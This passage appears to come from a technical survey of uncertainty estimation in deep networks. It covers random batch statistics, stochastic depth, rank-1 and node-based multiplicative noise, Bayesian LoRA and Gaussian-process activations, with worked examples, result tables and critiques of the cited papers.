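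The critique is strongest on the effect of dataset size. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, but batches of 32 vary about as much when drawn from a million examples as from a thousand. The batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, N, for the variance to fall in proportion to 1/N, as a posterior's usually does. On small datasets the noise can be too low, because if there are only 32 training examples and every batch contains all of them, the noise is zero, although a posterior would be wide.

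Their claim that batch normalisation doesn't change the optimum of other variational methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, is not exactly true, because the average loss over random statistics isn't the loss at the average statistics. If the loss were the square of the normalised value, V alone would raise its average by 1/n. In one experiment, Shekhovtsov and Flach found that the training loss on the same data was about ten times lower with population statistics than with batch statistics. The claim is approximately true for large batches, but Monte Carlo batch normalisation then produces little uncertainty.

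Users have little control over the noise because they choose the batch size to suit memory and training speed. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the best variational objective. This requires retraining the network for each size, and the objective includes the KL term that needed many assumptions. A dropout rate is also usually fixed, but users can change it without changing how the optimiser works.

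Shekhovtsov and Flach computed the loss on 32 examples and the batch statistics on those plus 992 others. Validation accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.4%, which suggests that the noise had been helping slightly. This method lets the user control the noise separately from the batch size used for the loss, but it processes 32 times as many images per step. It still sets one noise level for the whole network, apart from differences in feature-map size, so it can't use the data to increase the noise for poorly determined units.

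### Skipping whole residual branches

A residual network consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input, y = x + F(x). Huang and colleagues introduced stochastic depth in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) to make very deep networks of this kind easier to train. For each batch, training skips a random set of blocks, leaving y = x. The survival probability of block l out of L is

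pₗ = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L)

Here p is the probability of keeping a block. With their setting of p_L = 0.5, early blocks nearly always survive and the last one survives half the time. A 54-block network keeps about 40 blocks on average, and usually between 37 and 43. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) notes that no principled guidelines exist for choosing these probabilities.

Normally the full network makes the predictions. Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth keeps skipping blocks at test time and averages several passes. Take two blocks with F₁(x) = x and F₂(x) = 2x, each with survival probability 0.5, and double the surviving corrections to preserve the mean. An input of 1 has four possible outputs:

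```
both skipped     1
first kept       1 + 2(1)  =  3
second kept      1 + 2(2)  =  5
both kept        3 + 2(6)  = 15
```

Their mean is 6, the same as the full network's output without doubling, and their variance is 29. In a nonlinear network, the two generally differ.

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) try to formally link random layer skipping to variational inference. Their approximate posterior q sets each block's weights either to their trained values or all to zero. A training pass with random skips then estimates the expected log-likelihood, as a dropout pass does. The KL term is infinite, as it is for dropout. They call its calculation "ill-posed" and use weight decay instead.

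Seo, Seo and Han (2018), in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, had already derived this link by replacing each of the two settings with a narrow Gaussian. They also included the scales and shifts of batch normalisation among the parameters that become zero, since a block with zero weights could otherwise still produce an output. Wandzik, Vicente Garcia and Krüger (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Residual Neural Networks*, gave another derivation and had already used the name Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth.

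The quasi-KL divergence, which Hron and colleagues developed for dropout, is a better fix. It gives each block a penalty of pₗ‖Wₗ‖²/(2v), where pₗ is the block's survival probability and v is the prior variance, minus the entropy of the coin flip that decides whether to skip the block. Müller and colleagues write the same weight decay for every block. If survival probabilities differ, this corresponds to a narrower prior for blocks that are skipped more often. The objective is therefore as defensible as dropout's.

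The distribution over networks is very coarse. ResNet50 has 16 residual blocks, so each draw takes 16 coin flips, and at most 65,536 networks are possible. Dropout on every input node would take 24,579 flips. Skipping a block removes all its filters together, and every network that keeps the block uses the same filters in it. Differences between passes can reflect uncertainty about whether a block matters, but not about an individual filter inside it.

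The survival probabilities also don't depend on how well each shortened network fits the data. Training can adjust the weights to reduce disagreement among these networks, and *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic depth tolerate skipped layers after deployment. Wandzik and colleagues found lower uncertainty in a face-recognition network trained on 1,000 people than in one trained on 100. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but the entropy they measured doesn't isolate it.

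### Experiments with stochastic depth

Wandzik and colleagues compared the methods on a 110-layer residual network, using 50 random passes. Their dropout removed whole feature maps, and they used the batch-normalisation method from Atanov and colleagues.

| Method | NLL, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | NLL, house numbers | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
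| Ordinary network | 0.270 | 1.355 | 0.132 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.033 |
| Dropout | 0.200 | 0.901 | 0.121 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.061 |
| Random batch statistics | 0.358 | 1.472 | 0.401 | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.066 |
| Stochastic depth | 0.189 | 0.936 | 0.128 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

Stochastic depth and dropout have similar scores throughout, and random batch statistics have the worst NLL on all three datasets. The ordinary network's ECE of 0.199 on CIFAR-10 looks suspicious. Its error rate was only 5.6%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.056, and the rest would have to come from underconfidence. The NLL figures are safer to compare.

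Müller and colleagues moved to object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and labels them. They added random layers to three pretrained detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, and fine-tuned them on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They compared this method with Monte Carlo dropout and DropBlock, which removes contiguous patches of a feature map. For each method, they chose the setting that best balanced detection accuracy (mAP) and uncertainty ranking. They scored the ranking with AUARC, the average accuracy as the least certain detections are progressively discarded.

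| Detector | Method | mAP | ECE | Brier score × 1,000 | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 5.36 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | 0.258 | 0.200 | 5.22 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 5.97 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 2.43 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | DropBlock | 0.473 | 0.063 | 2.08 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 1.93 | 0.778 |
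| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 5.07 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | DropBlock | 0.420 | 0.077 | 6.64 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 6.08 | 0.784 |

Compared with dropout, stochastic depth had better ECE on two detectors and better AUARC on all three, but a worse Brier score on two and slightly lower accuracy on all three. Müller and colleagues conclude that stochastic depth gives better calibration, but that claim is too strong for such mixed results. The comparison also has no ordinary single-pass detector, so it doesn't measure how much any of the methods improves calibration.

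The settings differ as well. For YOLOv8x, the dropout version randomises the last 15 layers at a rate of 0.20, and the stochastic-depth version randomises the first 15 at 0.05. The minimum confidence for counting a detection also differs, and Müller and colleagues found that this threshold affected the balance between accuracy and ranking more than any other setting. Only the RT-DETRx comparison with dropout uses identical settings, and there stochastic depth lowers ECE by 0.015 and mAP by 0.021. Averages over many workable settings give some further evidence that stochastic depth lowers ECE. With noise in either the earlier or the later half of the layers, it had lower ECE in four of six comparisons and was nearly tied in the other two.

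The method can be coarse. In the chosen Faster R-CNN setting, it randomises only "layer 4" of a ResNet-50, with a drop rate of 0.10. If "layer 4" means the last stage, which has three residual blocks, only eight networks are possible, and about 15 of the 20 passes use the full network.

The published pseudocode computes a branch's output before multiplying it by zero or one, so it saves none of the computation that skipping the block could avoid. It also draws a separate mask for each image, so all the boxes within an image come from the same network, but joint predictions across images would need a shared mask.

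## Learned noise on each unit

Batch normalisation and stochastic depth give a whole network or block one noise level, which the data barely affect. A more flexible design gives every unit a random multiplier with its own prior and fits the multiplier's distribution to the data during training. Units that the data determine well can then have less noise than others.

### Rank-1 networks

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, put multipliers on both sides of each weight matrix. A vector z has one entry per input of the layer, a vector r has one entry per output, and the random weight matrix is

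W′ = W ∘ (r zᵀ)

The weight from input j to output i becomes rᵢ·wᵢⱼ·zⱼ. The outer product r zᵀ has rank 1, hence the name, although W′ generally has the same rank as W. Take the earlier layer with three inputs and two outputs, and let z = (0.5, 2, 1) and r = (2, 1):

```
W = [ 1   2  -1 ]    r zᵀ = [ 1    4   2 ]    W′ = [ 1    8  -2 ]
    [ 3   0   4 ]           [ 0.5  2   1 ]         [ 1.5  0   4 ]

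x = (2, 1, 1)        W′x = (8, 7)
```

The software can multiply the inputs by z, apply W to get (4, 7), and multiply the result by r, without ever building W′. Each example in a batch can therefore have its own noise draw with little overhead. Unlike local reparameterization, this method is exact for convolutional and recurrent layers and works with any noise distribution.

With noise on the inputs alone, the weights 1 and 3 in the first column keep their ratio in every draw. The second vector lets this ratio change, and here the weights become 1 and 1.5. The zero weight stays zero, and the distribution over weights is still singular. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has only 2,000 random numbers for its million weights.

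Training fits a distribution q to the multipliers and a single value to each entry of W. It maximises

L = E_q[log p(D | W, r, z)] − KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + log p(W)

The last term is ordinary weight decay. As in Concrete Dropout, the likelihood has more influence as the amount of data grows, but here it can reduce the noise on each unit separately.

The distribution q is a mixture of K Gaussian or Cauchy components, meant to imitate an ensemble whose members found different solutions. Dusenberry and colleagues say that ten components add 0.4% to the parameters of ResNet-50, while ten separate networks add 900%. But their results table lists 25.6 million parameters for the ordinary network and 26.0 million with four components, an increase of 1.6%. At that rate, ten components would add about 4%.

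On CIFAR-10, scores improved as K rose from 1 to 8 and fell at 16, perhaps because each training batch then held fewer distinct images. The main experiments used four components. The table compares their results with those of other methods, on ordinary test images and on versions corrupted in 15 ways, such as by blurring, at five levels of severity. BatchEnsemble learns several pairs of r and z without adding noise to them.

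| Method | Parameters, millions | NLL | NLL, corrupted | ECE | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.5 | 0.159 | 1.05 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.5 | 0.160 | 1.27 | 0.024 | 0.166 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 73 | 0.214 | 1.46 | 0.029 | 0.181 |
| BatchEnsemble | 36.6 | 0.143 | 1.02 | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 36.6 | 0.128 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
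| Rank-1, Cauchy | 36.6 | 0.120 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 146 | 0.114 | 0.81 | 0.010 | 0.087 |

The improvement from BatchEnsemble to rank-1 networks suggests that noise around each component helps, beyond the benefit of having several components. The network with Gaussian weights did worse than the ordinary one even after an extensive search over settings, but this is weaker evidence about the value of a weight posterior, because Dusenberry and colleagues blame noisy optimisation and priors that constrained the weights too strongly.

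Another result shows that better inference does not always mean better prediction. With a mixture, one can average the components' probabilities and then take the logarithm, or average their log probabilities. The first method gives a tighter bound on log p(D), so it is the better choice under variational theory. However, averaging the log probabilities gave better predictions on CIFAR-10, although the two methods had nearly identical training scores.

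Dusenberry and colleagues also prove that multipliers can reproduce the local effect of certain random perturbations of the full weight matrix. The theorem assumes that the perturbations scale with the trained weights, and it doesn't show that a real posterior has this form.

### Node-based networks and the entropy term

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, use almost the same model. Starting from f⁰ = x, layer l computes

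hˡ = (Wˡ(zˡ ∘ fˡ⁻¹) + bˡ) ∘ rˡ

fˡ = φ(hˡ)

where φ is the activation function. They also test versions with only z or only r. Every multiplier has a Gaussian prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30 or 0.40 depending on the network, and q is a mixture of up to four Gaussians. Within each component, the multipliers are independent.

WideResNet-28x10 has 9,475 input nodes, so a mean and a standard deviation per node for each of four components would add about 76,000 parameters, compared with 36 million for independent Gaussian weights.

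The main addition is a reward for noise. With H(q) for the entropy of the multipliers' distribution, which grows as the distribution widens, the new objective is

L_γ = L + γH(q)

Setting γ to zero gives the usual variational objective. Trinh and colleagues show that when γ is positive, training approximates the posterior raised to the power 1/(1 + γ) and normalized. Researchers call this flatter distribution a "hot" posterior. If the exact posterior of a multiplier were Gaussian with variance 0.01, γ = 1 would raise the variance to 0.02 and γ = 3 to 0.04.

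The noise can still shrink as data accumulate, but the designer now partly controls its size. Some extra spread might correct variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty, but Trinh and colleagues add it to make the network robust to damaged images.

### Noise as simulated corruption

Their argument is easiest to see in the first layer. Multiplying the input by z is the same as adding a corruption, because

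z ∘ x = x + (z − 1) ∘ x

For x = (2, 1, 1) and z = (0.5, 2, 1), the corruption is (−1, 1, 0). The network is trained to give the right answer under many such draws, so it is in effect trained on corrupted inputs.

In deeper layers the link is indirect. A blurred image shifts the activations in every layer. If the shifted output falls within the range that the noise produces during training, the network has probably learned to label it correctly. ReLU units can weaken a shift as it passes through the network, so Trinh and colleagues put noise in every layer.

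To test the idea, they trained two versions of a small network on CIFAR-10, with initial noise of standard deviation 0.16 and 0.32. They then gave both networks 95 corrupted versions of a test image, covering 19 types of corruption at five severities. More of the corrupted outputs fell inside the noisier network's range, and that network also had a lower NLL at every severity and on clean images.

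For a given draw of the noise, Trinh and colleagues also searched for a small corruption of the image that would move the average network's output to the noisy output. They did this eight times for each of 1,024 test images. Each network performed well on the corruptions recovered from its own noise, and the noisier network performed better on the other network's corruptions than the other network did on its. They call this a proof of concept. The search finds the closest match available, so it doesn't prove that every draw corresponds to a realistic corruption.

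In larger experiments on CIFAR-100, raising γ improved performance up to a point and then harmed it, and the best value was higher for more severe corruptions. More mixture components helped on corrupted images but made little difference on clean ones. Noise on the outputs alone did about as well as noise on both inputs and outputs, whereas Dusenberry and colleagues had found that using both was best under corruption.

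In the final comparison, Trinh and colleagues used four components, output noise and 30 random passes. Their baselines included SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights visited late in training, and a sampling method related to HMC. Node-based networks had the best NLL and error on CIFAR-100, while SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. The node-based networks had worse ECE than the baselines on clean CIFAR-100 images, but their ECE stayed fairly stable as corruption increased, while the baselines' ECE rose quickly. Training a node-based ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took 18,093 seconds, compared with 4,528 for SWAG, because each training image needed four noise samples.

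The entropy term also made wrong labels harder to memorise. When Trinh and colleagues mislabelled part of CIFAR-10, raising γ increased the loss on the mislabelled examples much faster than on the correctly labelled ones.

These benefits are possible without a posterior over the multipliers. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) uses random multiplicative noise only during training. Its method, DAMP, also improves robustness to corruption and takes the same compute to train as ordinary gradient descent. If robustness is the only goal, fitting a distribution may be unnecessary.

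### Later comparisons and language models

Toure and Stephens included rank-1 multipliers in their 2026 comparison of networks trained from scratch. The tasks were predicting deaths in intensive care, forecasting air pollution and classifying film reviews. They tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on data from newborn patients, another city and news articles, respectively.

| Task and measure | Rank-1 multipliers | Independent Gaussian weights | Ensemble of five |
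|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, NLL | 0.317 | 0.401 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care, OOD AUROC | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
| Air pollution, ECE | 0.307 | 0.111 | 0.317 |
| Air pollution, OOD AUROC | 0.580 | 0.492 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews, NLL | 0.507 | 0.552 | 0.434 |
| Film reviews, OOD AUROC | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.657 |

Rank-1 multipliers had lower NLL than Gaussian weights in both classification tasks, but their calibration was much worse in forecasting, where their prediction intervals contained 45% of outcomes, against 79% for Gaussian weights. The OOD differences on intensive care and film reviews are small relative to the variation between runs. Learned unit noise therefore isn't a consistently good substitute for weight noise, although it needs fewer parameters.

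The savings matter more in language models. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, add noise to the correction that LoRA learns for frozen weights W₀. Their method, ScalaBL, uses

W = W₀ + B·diag(s)·A

where A reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, s multiplies each by a learned Gaussian variable, and B expands the result. A related method, BLoB, puts Gaussian noise on every entry of A. The table shows ECE for a model with 7 billion parameters. The chemistry questions test a model fine-tuned on school-level science.

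| Method | Extra parameters | ECE, pronoun puzzles | ECE, school science | ECE, university chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0 | 20.14% | 10.11% | 23.29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0 | 20.15% | 10.06% | 23.74% |
| BLoB, noise on weights | 1.6 million | 7.88% | 4.03% | 16.21% |
| ScalaBL, noise on units | 912 | 8.88% | 5.03% | 16.94% |

Learned multipliers give most of the calibration improvement with very few parameters, but they don't reduce computation at prediction time, since both methods average ten passes. The gap between ScalaBL and BLoB on the pronoun puzzles was larger with a 32-billion-parameter model, where ECE was 12.85% for ordinary LoRA, 10.92% for ScalaBL and 7.49% for BLoB.

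*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) also puts learned noise on these few internal units, mainly to choose how many of them to keep. Better calibration is a by-product.

A later benchmark makes the calibration results less impressive. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that temperature scaling, the one-number correction that Guo and colleagues used, often performs about as well as Bayesian adaptation on the usual tests. Many of those tests leave little room for fine-tuning to help. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On the pronoun puzzles, where fine-tuning helps more, the performance of all methods converged as the training set grew.

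### Two readings of unit noise

One can treat these networks as approximations to the posterior over all weights, but the approximation is severely restricted, and its KL divergence is undefined for the same reason as with dropout. One can instead treat the multipliers as the model's only random variables and W as ordinary parameters, which avoids the undefined KL divergence. With thousands of random variables instead of millions, variational inference may come close to the exact posterior, although this is the posterior of a different model from the one with random weights.

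It is uncertain how closely this approximates Bayesian inference, because the main experiments with rank-1 and node-based networks measure predictions, and independent Gaussians can miss correlations between multipliers in different layers. Trinh and colleagues also blur the two readings by including W in q as a single point while giving it a Gaussian prior. This adds an infinite constant to the KL divergence, and their derivation drops that constant. Treating W as a penalised parameter gives the same training objective without the infinite constant.

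Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018) apply the changed-model reading to dropout in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*. Suppose a weight v has a Gaussian prior with variance σ², and a unit's noise ξ multiplies it. For any given ξ, the product ξv is Gaussian with variance ξ²σ². Averaging over ξ gives a Gaussian scale mixture, a blend of Gaussians with different variances. A noisy network with a Gaussian prior is therefore exactly the same model as a noise-free network with this mixture prior, provided all the outgoing weights of a unit share one ξ. This holds for any activation function because the noise acts only through the product ξv.

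For dropout, ξ is zero or one, which gives a "spike-and-slab" prior, where the weight is exactly zero with probability p and otherwise comes from the Gaussian. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) made this connection earlier, and Kuo and Mallick used the same construction for linear regression in 1998. Nalisnick and colleagues extend it to stochastic depth, where all the weights in a layer share one random scale.

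They also explain what dropout training optimises. A search for the most plausible W after averaging over the noise would maximise

log E_ξ[p(D | W, ξ)] + log p(W)

Dropout takes the logarithm of the data's probability before averaging over masks, which gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability. If the data have probability 0.9 under one mask and 0.1 under another, and the masks are equally likely, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, while the average logarithm is −1.20. Dropout therefore penalises a network heavily if even a few masks fit badly.

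Giving more weight to masks that fit the data well tightens the bound. In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, this weighting gave the best test log-likelihood on five of seven regression datasets. On the energy dataset, its negative log-likelihood was 1.34, compared with 1.72 for dropout. The dropout scores came from Gal and Ghahramani's earlier experiments, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

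### Which objections remain

Nalisnick and colleagues point out that their reading avoids two objections to Bayesian dropout. The first is that a fixed dropout rate shows a failure to learn. In this reading, the rate belongs to the prior, which shouldn't change as data accumulate. The second is Hron and colleagues' objection to the log-uniform prior, which doesn't apply because this reading uses other priors and needs no KL term.

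This justifies dropout training, but not the spread of its predictions. Monte Carlo dropout draws masks from the prior at test time, whereas Bayesian prediction would draw them from the posterior. Suppose a unit has a 50% prior chance of being active, and keeping it improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per example. After 1,000 examples, the posterior odds of keeping it are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, but dropout would still remove it in half of the passes. Rank-1 and node-based networks address this by fitting q to the data.

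They still have only point estimates for the weight matrices, and this can hide uncertainty exactly where data are missing. Consider the model

y = w₁z₁x₁ + w₂z₂x₂

and suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. The data then give no information about w₂, so weight decay pushes its trained value towards zero. The multiplier z₂ keeps its prior, but at the new input (0, 1) the output w₂z₂ is close to zero in every draw. A full posterior would leave w₂ as uncertain as its prior. With a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation of the output would be 1 instead of almost 0.

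The point estimates can also overfit, since only weight decay restrains them. Sharma and colleagues found that good predictions may not require every weight to be random. However, the uncertainty still depends on which quantities the designer randomises.

### Noise that describes the input

The variational information bottleneck also learns noise for internal units, but it computes the noise from each input. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), an encoder maps an input x to a distribution p(z | x), and the rest of the network predicts the label from a sample of z. Training adjusts the noise to limit how much the sample reveals about x while preserving information about the label.

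A smudged digit can therefore have a noisy representation no matter how many digits the network has trained on. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018) uses this noise to measure both how much predictions vary across samples and how much information each input's representation keeps. Neither quantity is uncertainty about the model. In a node-based network, one draw of the multipliers gives a function that applies to every input, whereas a bottleneck has a different noise distribution for each input.

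The two kinds of noise can have similar training objectives. Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, also reward high entropy, but in their networks each layer predicts its noise level from the previous layer's output. Their prior on the activations is infinitely wide, and replacing it with a standard Gaussian turns the method into an information bottleneck. They expect the noise to be larger on images that are hard to classify, and they use it to calibrate the network by lowering its confidence on those images.

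*Exploring the Dimensions of a Variational Neuron* (2026) gives every unit a latent variable with a standard Gaussian prior, much like a node-based design. But each unit computes its approximate posterior from its input, so the noise again describes the input's representation.

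## Gaussian-process activation functions

Rank-1 and node-based networks multiply each unit's value by a random factor. Another option is to draw the activation function itself from a Gaussian process, so that its output has little randomness at pre-activations that are common in the training data and more elsewhere.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. By the definition in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function m(h) gives the expected value at input h, and a kernel k(h, h′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the RBF kernel,

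k(h, h′) = c² exp(−(h − h′)² / 2ℓ²)

where c² is the variance before any observations and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose someone observes values y at M inputs, with noise variance σ². Let K hold the covariances between those inputs and k* their covariances with a new input h. The posterior is then

mean(h) = m(h) + k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance(h) = k(h, h) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

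The observed values y affect only the mean. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the observations are.

### Training random activation functions

Morales-Álvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2021), in *Activation-Level Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give every unit its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and treat the weights as ordinary parameters. A unit with pre-activation h outputs f(h), where f is a random function with prior mean zero. The posterior is therefore over activation functions instead of weights. Drawing one f for every unit gives a complete network, but an ordinary ReLU network generally could not match it by changing its weights. *Gaussian Process Neurons* (2018) had proposed a similar model that uses formulas instead of sampling.

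Besides the RBF kernel, they tried a triangular kernel,

k(h, h′) = γ · max(1 − |h − h′|/ℓ, 0)

The triangular kernel produces piecewise linear functions, like ReLU, and its correlations fade faster with distance than those of the RBF kernel. With ℓ = 1, an exact observation at one point removes 78% of the variance at a point 0.5 away under the RBF kernel, but only 25% under the triangular kernel.

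Training uses variational inference. Each unit has a handful of inducing points, which are locations on its pre-activation axis, and a Gaussian q(u) over the function's values at those points. Between them, the Gaussian process interpolates. The objective is

L = Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | xₙ)] − Σ KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

where the second sum runs over units. Training adjusts q, the inducing points, the kernel and the weights together. Both distributions in the KL term are ordinary Gaussians over the same values, so it doesn't become infinite as it does for dropout. The labels also shape q, and their influence grows with the number of examples. This is a real approximate posterior, although the weights have only point estimates.

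Morales-Álvarez and colleagues average 100 samples to make a prediction. For each input, they draw every activation separately from its own one-dimensional Gaussian. As with local reparameterization, joint predictions for several inputs would require draws shared across those inputs. Here, those would be draws of whole activation functions.

### The gap between clusters

The main claimed advantage of this design is that it better captures uncertainty between two clusters of training data, where networks with independent Gaussian weights tend to be overconfident. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 points around −1 and 30 around 1 from a noisy sine curve. Uncertainty in the gap stayed low with Gaussian weights but increased with random activation functions. Far from the data, the predictions also returned to the average of the training targets, because the processes have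 mean zero.

They then used "gap splits" on six regression datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, trained on the first and last thirds, and tested on the middle third. The table shows the NLL for networks with one hidden layer, along with results for ordinary random splits.

| Dataset | Gap, Gaussian weights | Gap, RBF kernel | Gap, triangular kernel | Random split, Gaussian weights | Random split, triangular kernel |
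|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.29 | 5.19 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.56 |
| Concrete strength | 3.58 | 4.27 | 3.45 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| Energy efficiency | 114.84 | 39.93 | 3.99 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Naval propulsion | 2,186.30 | 379.55 | 30.47 | −5.38 | −4.81 |
| Red wine | 0.96 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.54 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 1.01 | 2.25 |

On the energy and naval data, random activation functions avoid the worst failures. All methods had mean-prediction errors on a similar scale, so the difference comes from their uncertainty estimates. But the RBF version did worse than Gaussian weights on the other four datasets, so the choice of kernel matters at least as much as moving the randomness from the weights to the activations. Even the triangular kernel had a very poor score of 30.47 on the naval data, though a second hidden layer lowered it to 2.38. On random splits,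 random-activation and random-weight methods had the same average rank.

A test input in a gap between training inputs can also give some units a pre-activation that occurred in training, because a unit's activation function receives only a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Suppose the training inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the test input is (0, 0). A unit with weights (0, 1) has a pre-activation of zero for all three, so the uncertainty in its activation function is the same for all three.

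The evidence on calibration is weaker. On two particle-physics datasets with millions of examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.22 and 0.35. This is poor, though better than the 0.43 to 0.53 of deep Gaussian processes, which use a more complex process in each unit.

### Adding uncertainty to a trained network

Training all these functions from scratch is impractical for a large pretrained model. Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) leaves the trained network frozen and adds only a variance. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues introduced it in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025), where they put a one-dimensional Gaussian process on each unit of the first hidden layer. They presented a larger version in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026).

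GAPA runs the training inputs through the network once and stores the pre-activations h₁, …, h_M at a chosen layer. It treats the network's own activations φ(h₁), …, φ(h_M) as the observations y and sets the prior mean to the original activation function, m = φ. In the formula for the posterior mean, y − m is then φ(hᵢ) − φ(hᵢ) = 0 at every stored point, so the correction is zero and the posterior mean at any h is φ(h). The variance formula doesn't involve y, so it is unchanged.

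Take a ReLU unit with c² = 1, ℓ = 1, no observation noise and stored pre-activations 0 and 2. The covariance between its values at those two points is exp(−2) = 0.135. For a new pre-activation of 1, halfway between them, both entries of k* are exp(−0.5) = 0.607:

```
K  = [ 1      0.135 ]      k* = (0.607, 0.607)
     [ 0.135  1     ]

K⁻¹k*    = (0.534, 0.534)
mean     = ReLU(1) + 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 0     = 1
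variance = 1 - (0.607 × 0.534 + 0.607 × 0.534) = 0.352
```

The same calculation at other points gives:

| Pre-activation | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (stored) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.981 |

Far from the stored points, the variance approaches the prior value of 1.

A real cache can hold millions of pre-activations, and exact conditioning takes time proportional to the cube of their number. The 2026 version therefore compresses the cache by k-means clustering, which replaces each group of nearby points with its average. For each test input, it conditions only on the nearest 50 or so averages. Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer points never lowers the variance, and describe the shortcut as conservative. In the example, conditioning on only one stored point at distance 1 would raise the variance from 0.352 to 0.632.

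The 2026 kernel also measures the distance between whole vectors of pre-activations, with one length scale for all units. Only the amplitude c differs between units, and GAPA sets it to the standard deviation of each unit's pre-activations. Apart from a small numerical constant, the variance of unit i is therefore cᵢ² times a novelty score that depends on the input but is the same for every unit in the layer.

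### Carrying the variance to the output

GAPA draws no random activations. It calculates how the variance passes through the remaining layers, so the network runs only once. For a linear layer, the rule is

variance of output i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² · variance of input j

For a nonlinear function g, GAPA uses the delta method, which replaces g with its tangent at the mean. The mean becomes g(mean), and the variance is multiplied by the squared slope. If a later layer also has Gaussian-process activations, it adds its own variance to the variance passed on from earlier layers.

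Suppose the next layer multiplies the unit above (mean 1, variance 0.352) by 2 and another unit (mean 2.1, variance 0.1) by −1, then adds the results. The sum has mean −0.1 and variance 4 × 0.352 + 0.1 = 1.51. If a ReLU follows, its value and slope at −0.1 are both zero, so the delta method gives an output with mean 0 and variance 0. The true output has mean 0.44 and variance 0.47, and is positive nearly half the time.

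The proof shows that each random activation has the original activation as its mean, but the next nonlinearity can still change the mean of the network's output. GAPA's main selling point is that its output stays the same as the original network's, and this holds because the delta method ignores that change.

In classification, GAPA can even change the predicted class, because it divides each class's logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before computing probabilities. For example, logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 2 and 0 become 2.25 and 2.5, reversing their order. The reported accuracies match the original network's, so either such reversals are rare or the predicted class is taken from the unscaled logits, which would prevent them.

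Researchers also use variance propagation with weight noise. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trace the idea back to Frey and Hinton, and note that Postels and colleagues used it to replace the random passes of dropout. If a weight has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and its input has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, the variance of the weighted sum is

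Σᵢ [(σᵢ² + μᵢ²)vᵢ + σᵢ²mᵢ²]

With exact inputs (vᵢ = 0), this is the local reparameterization formula. With exact weights (σᵢ² = 0), it is GAPA's linear rule.

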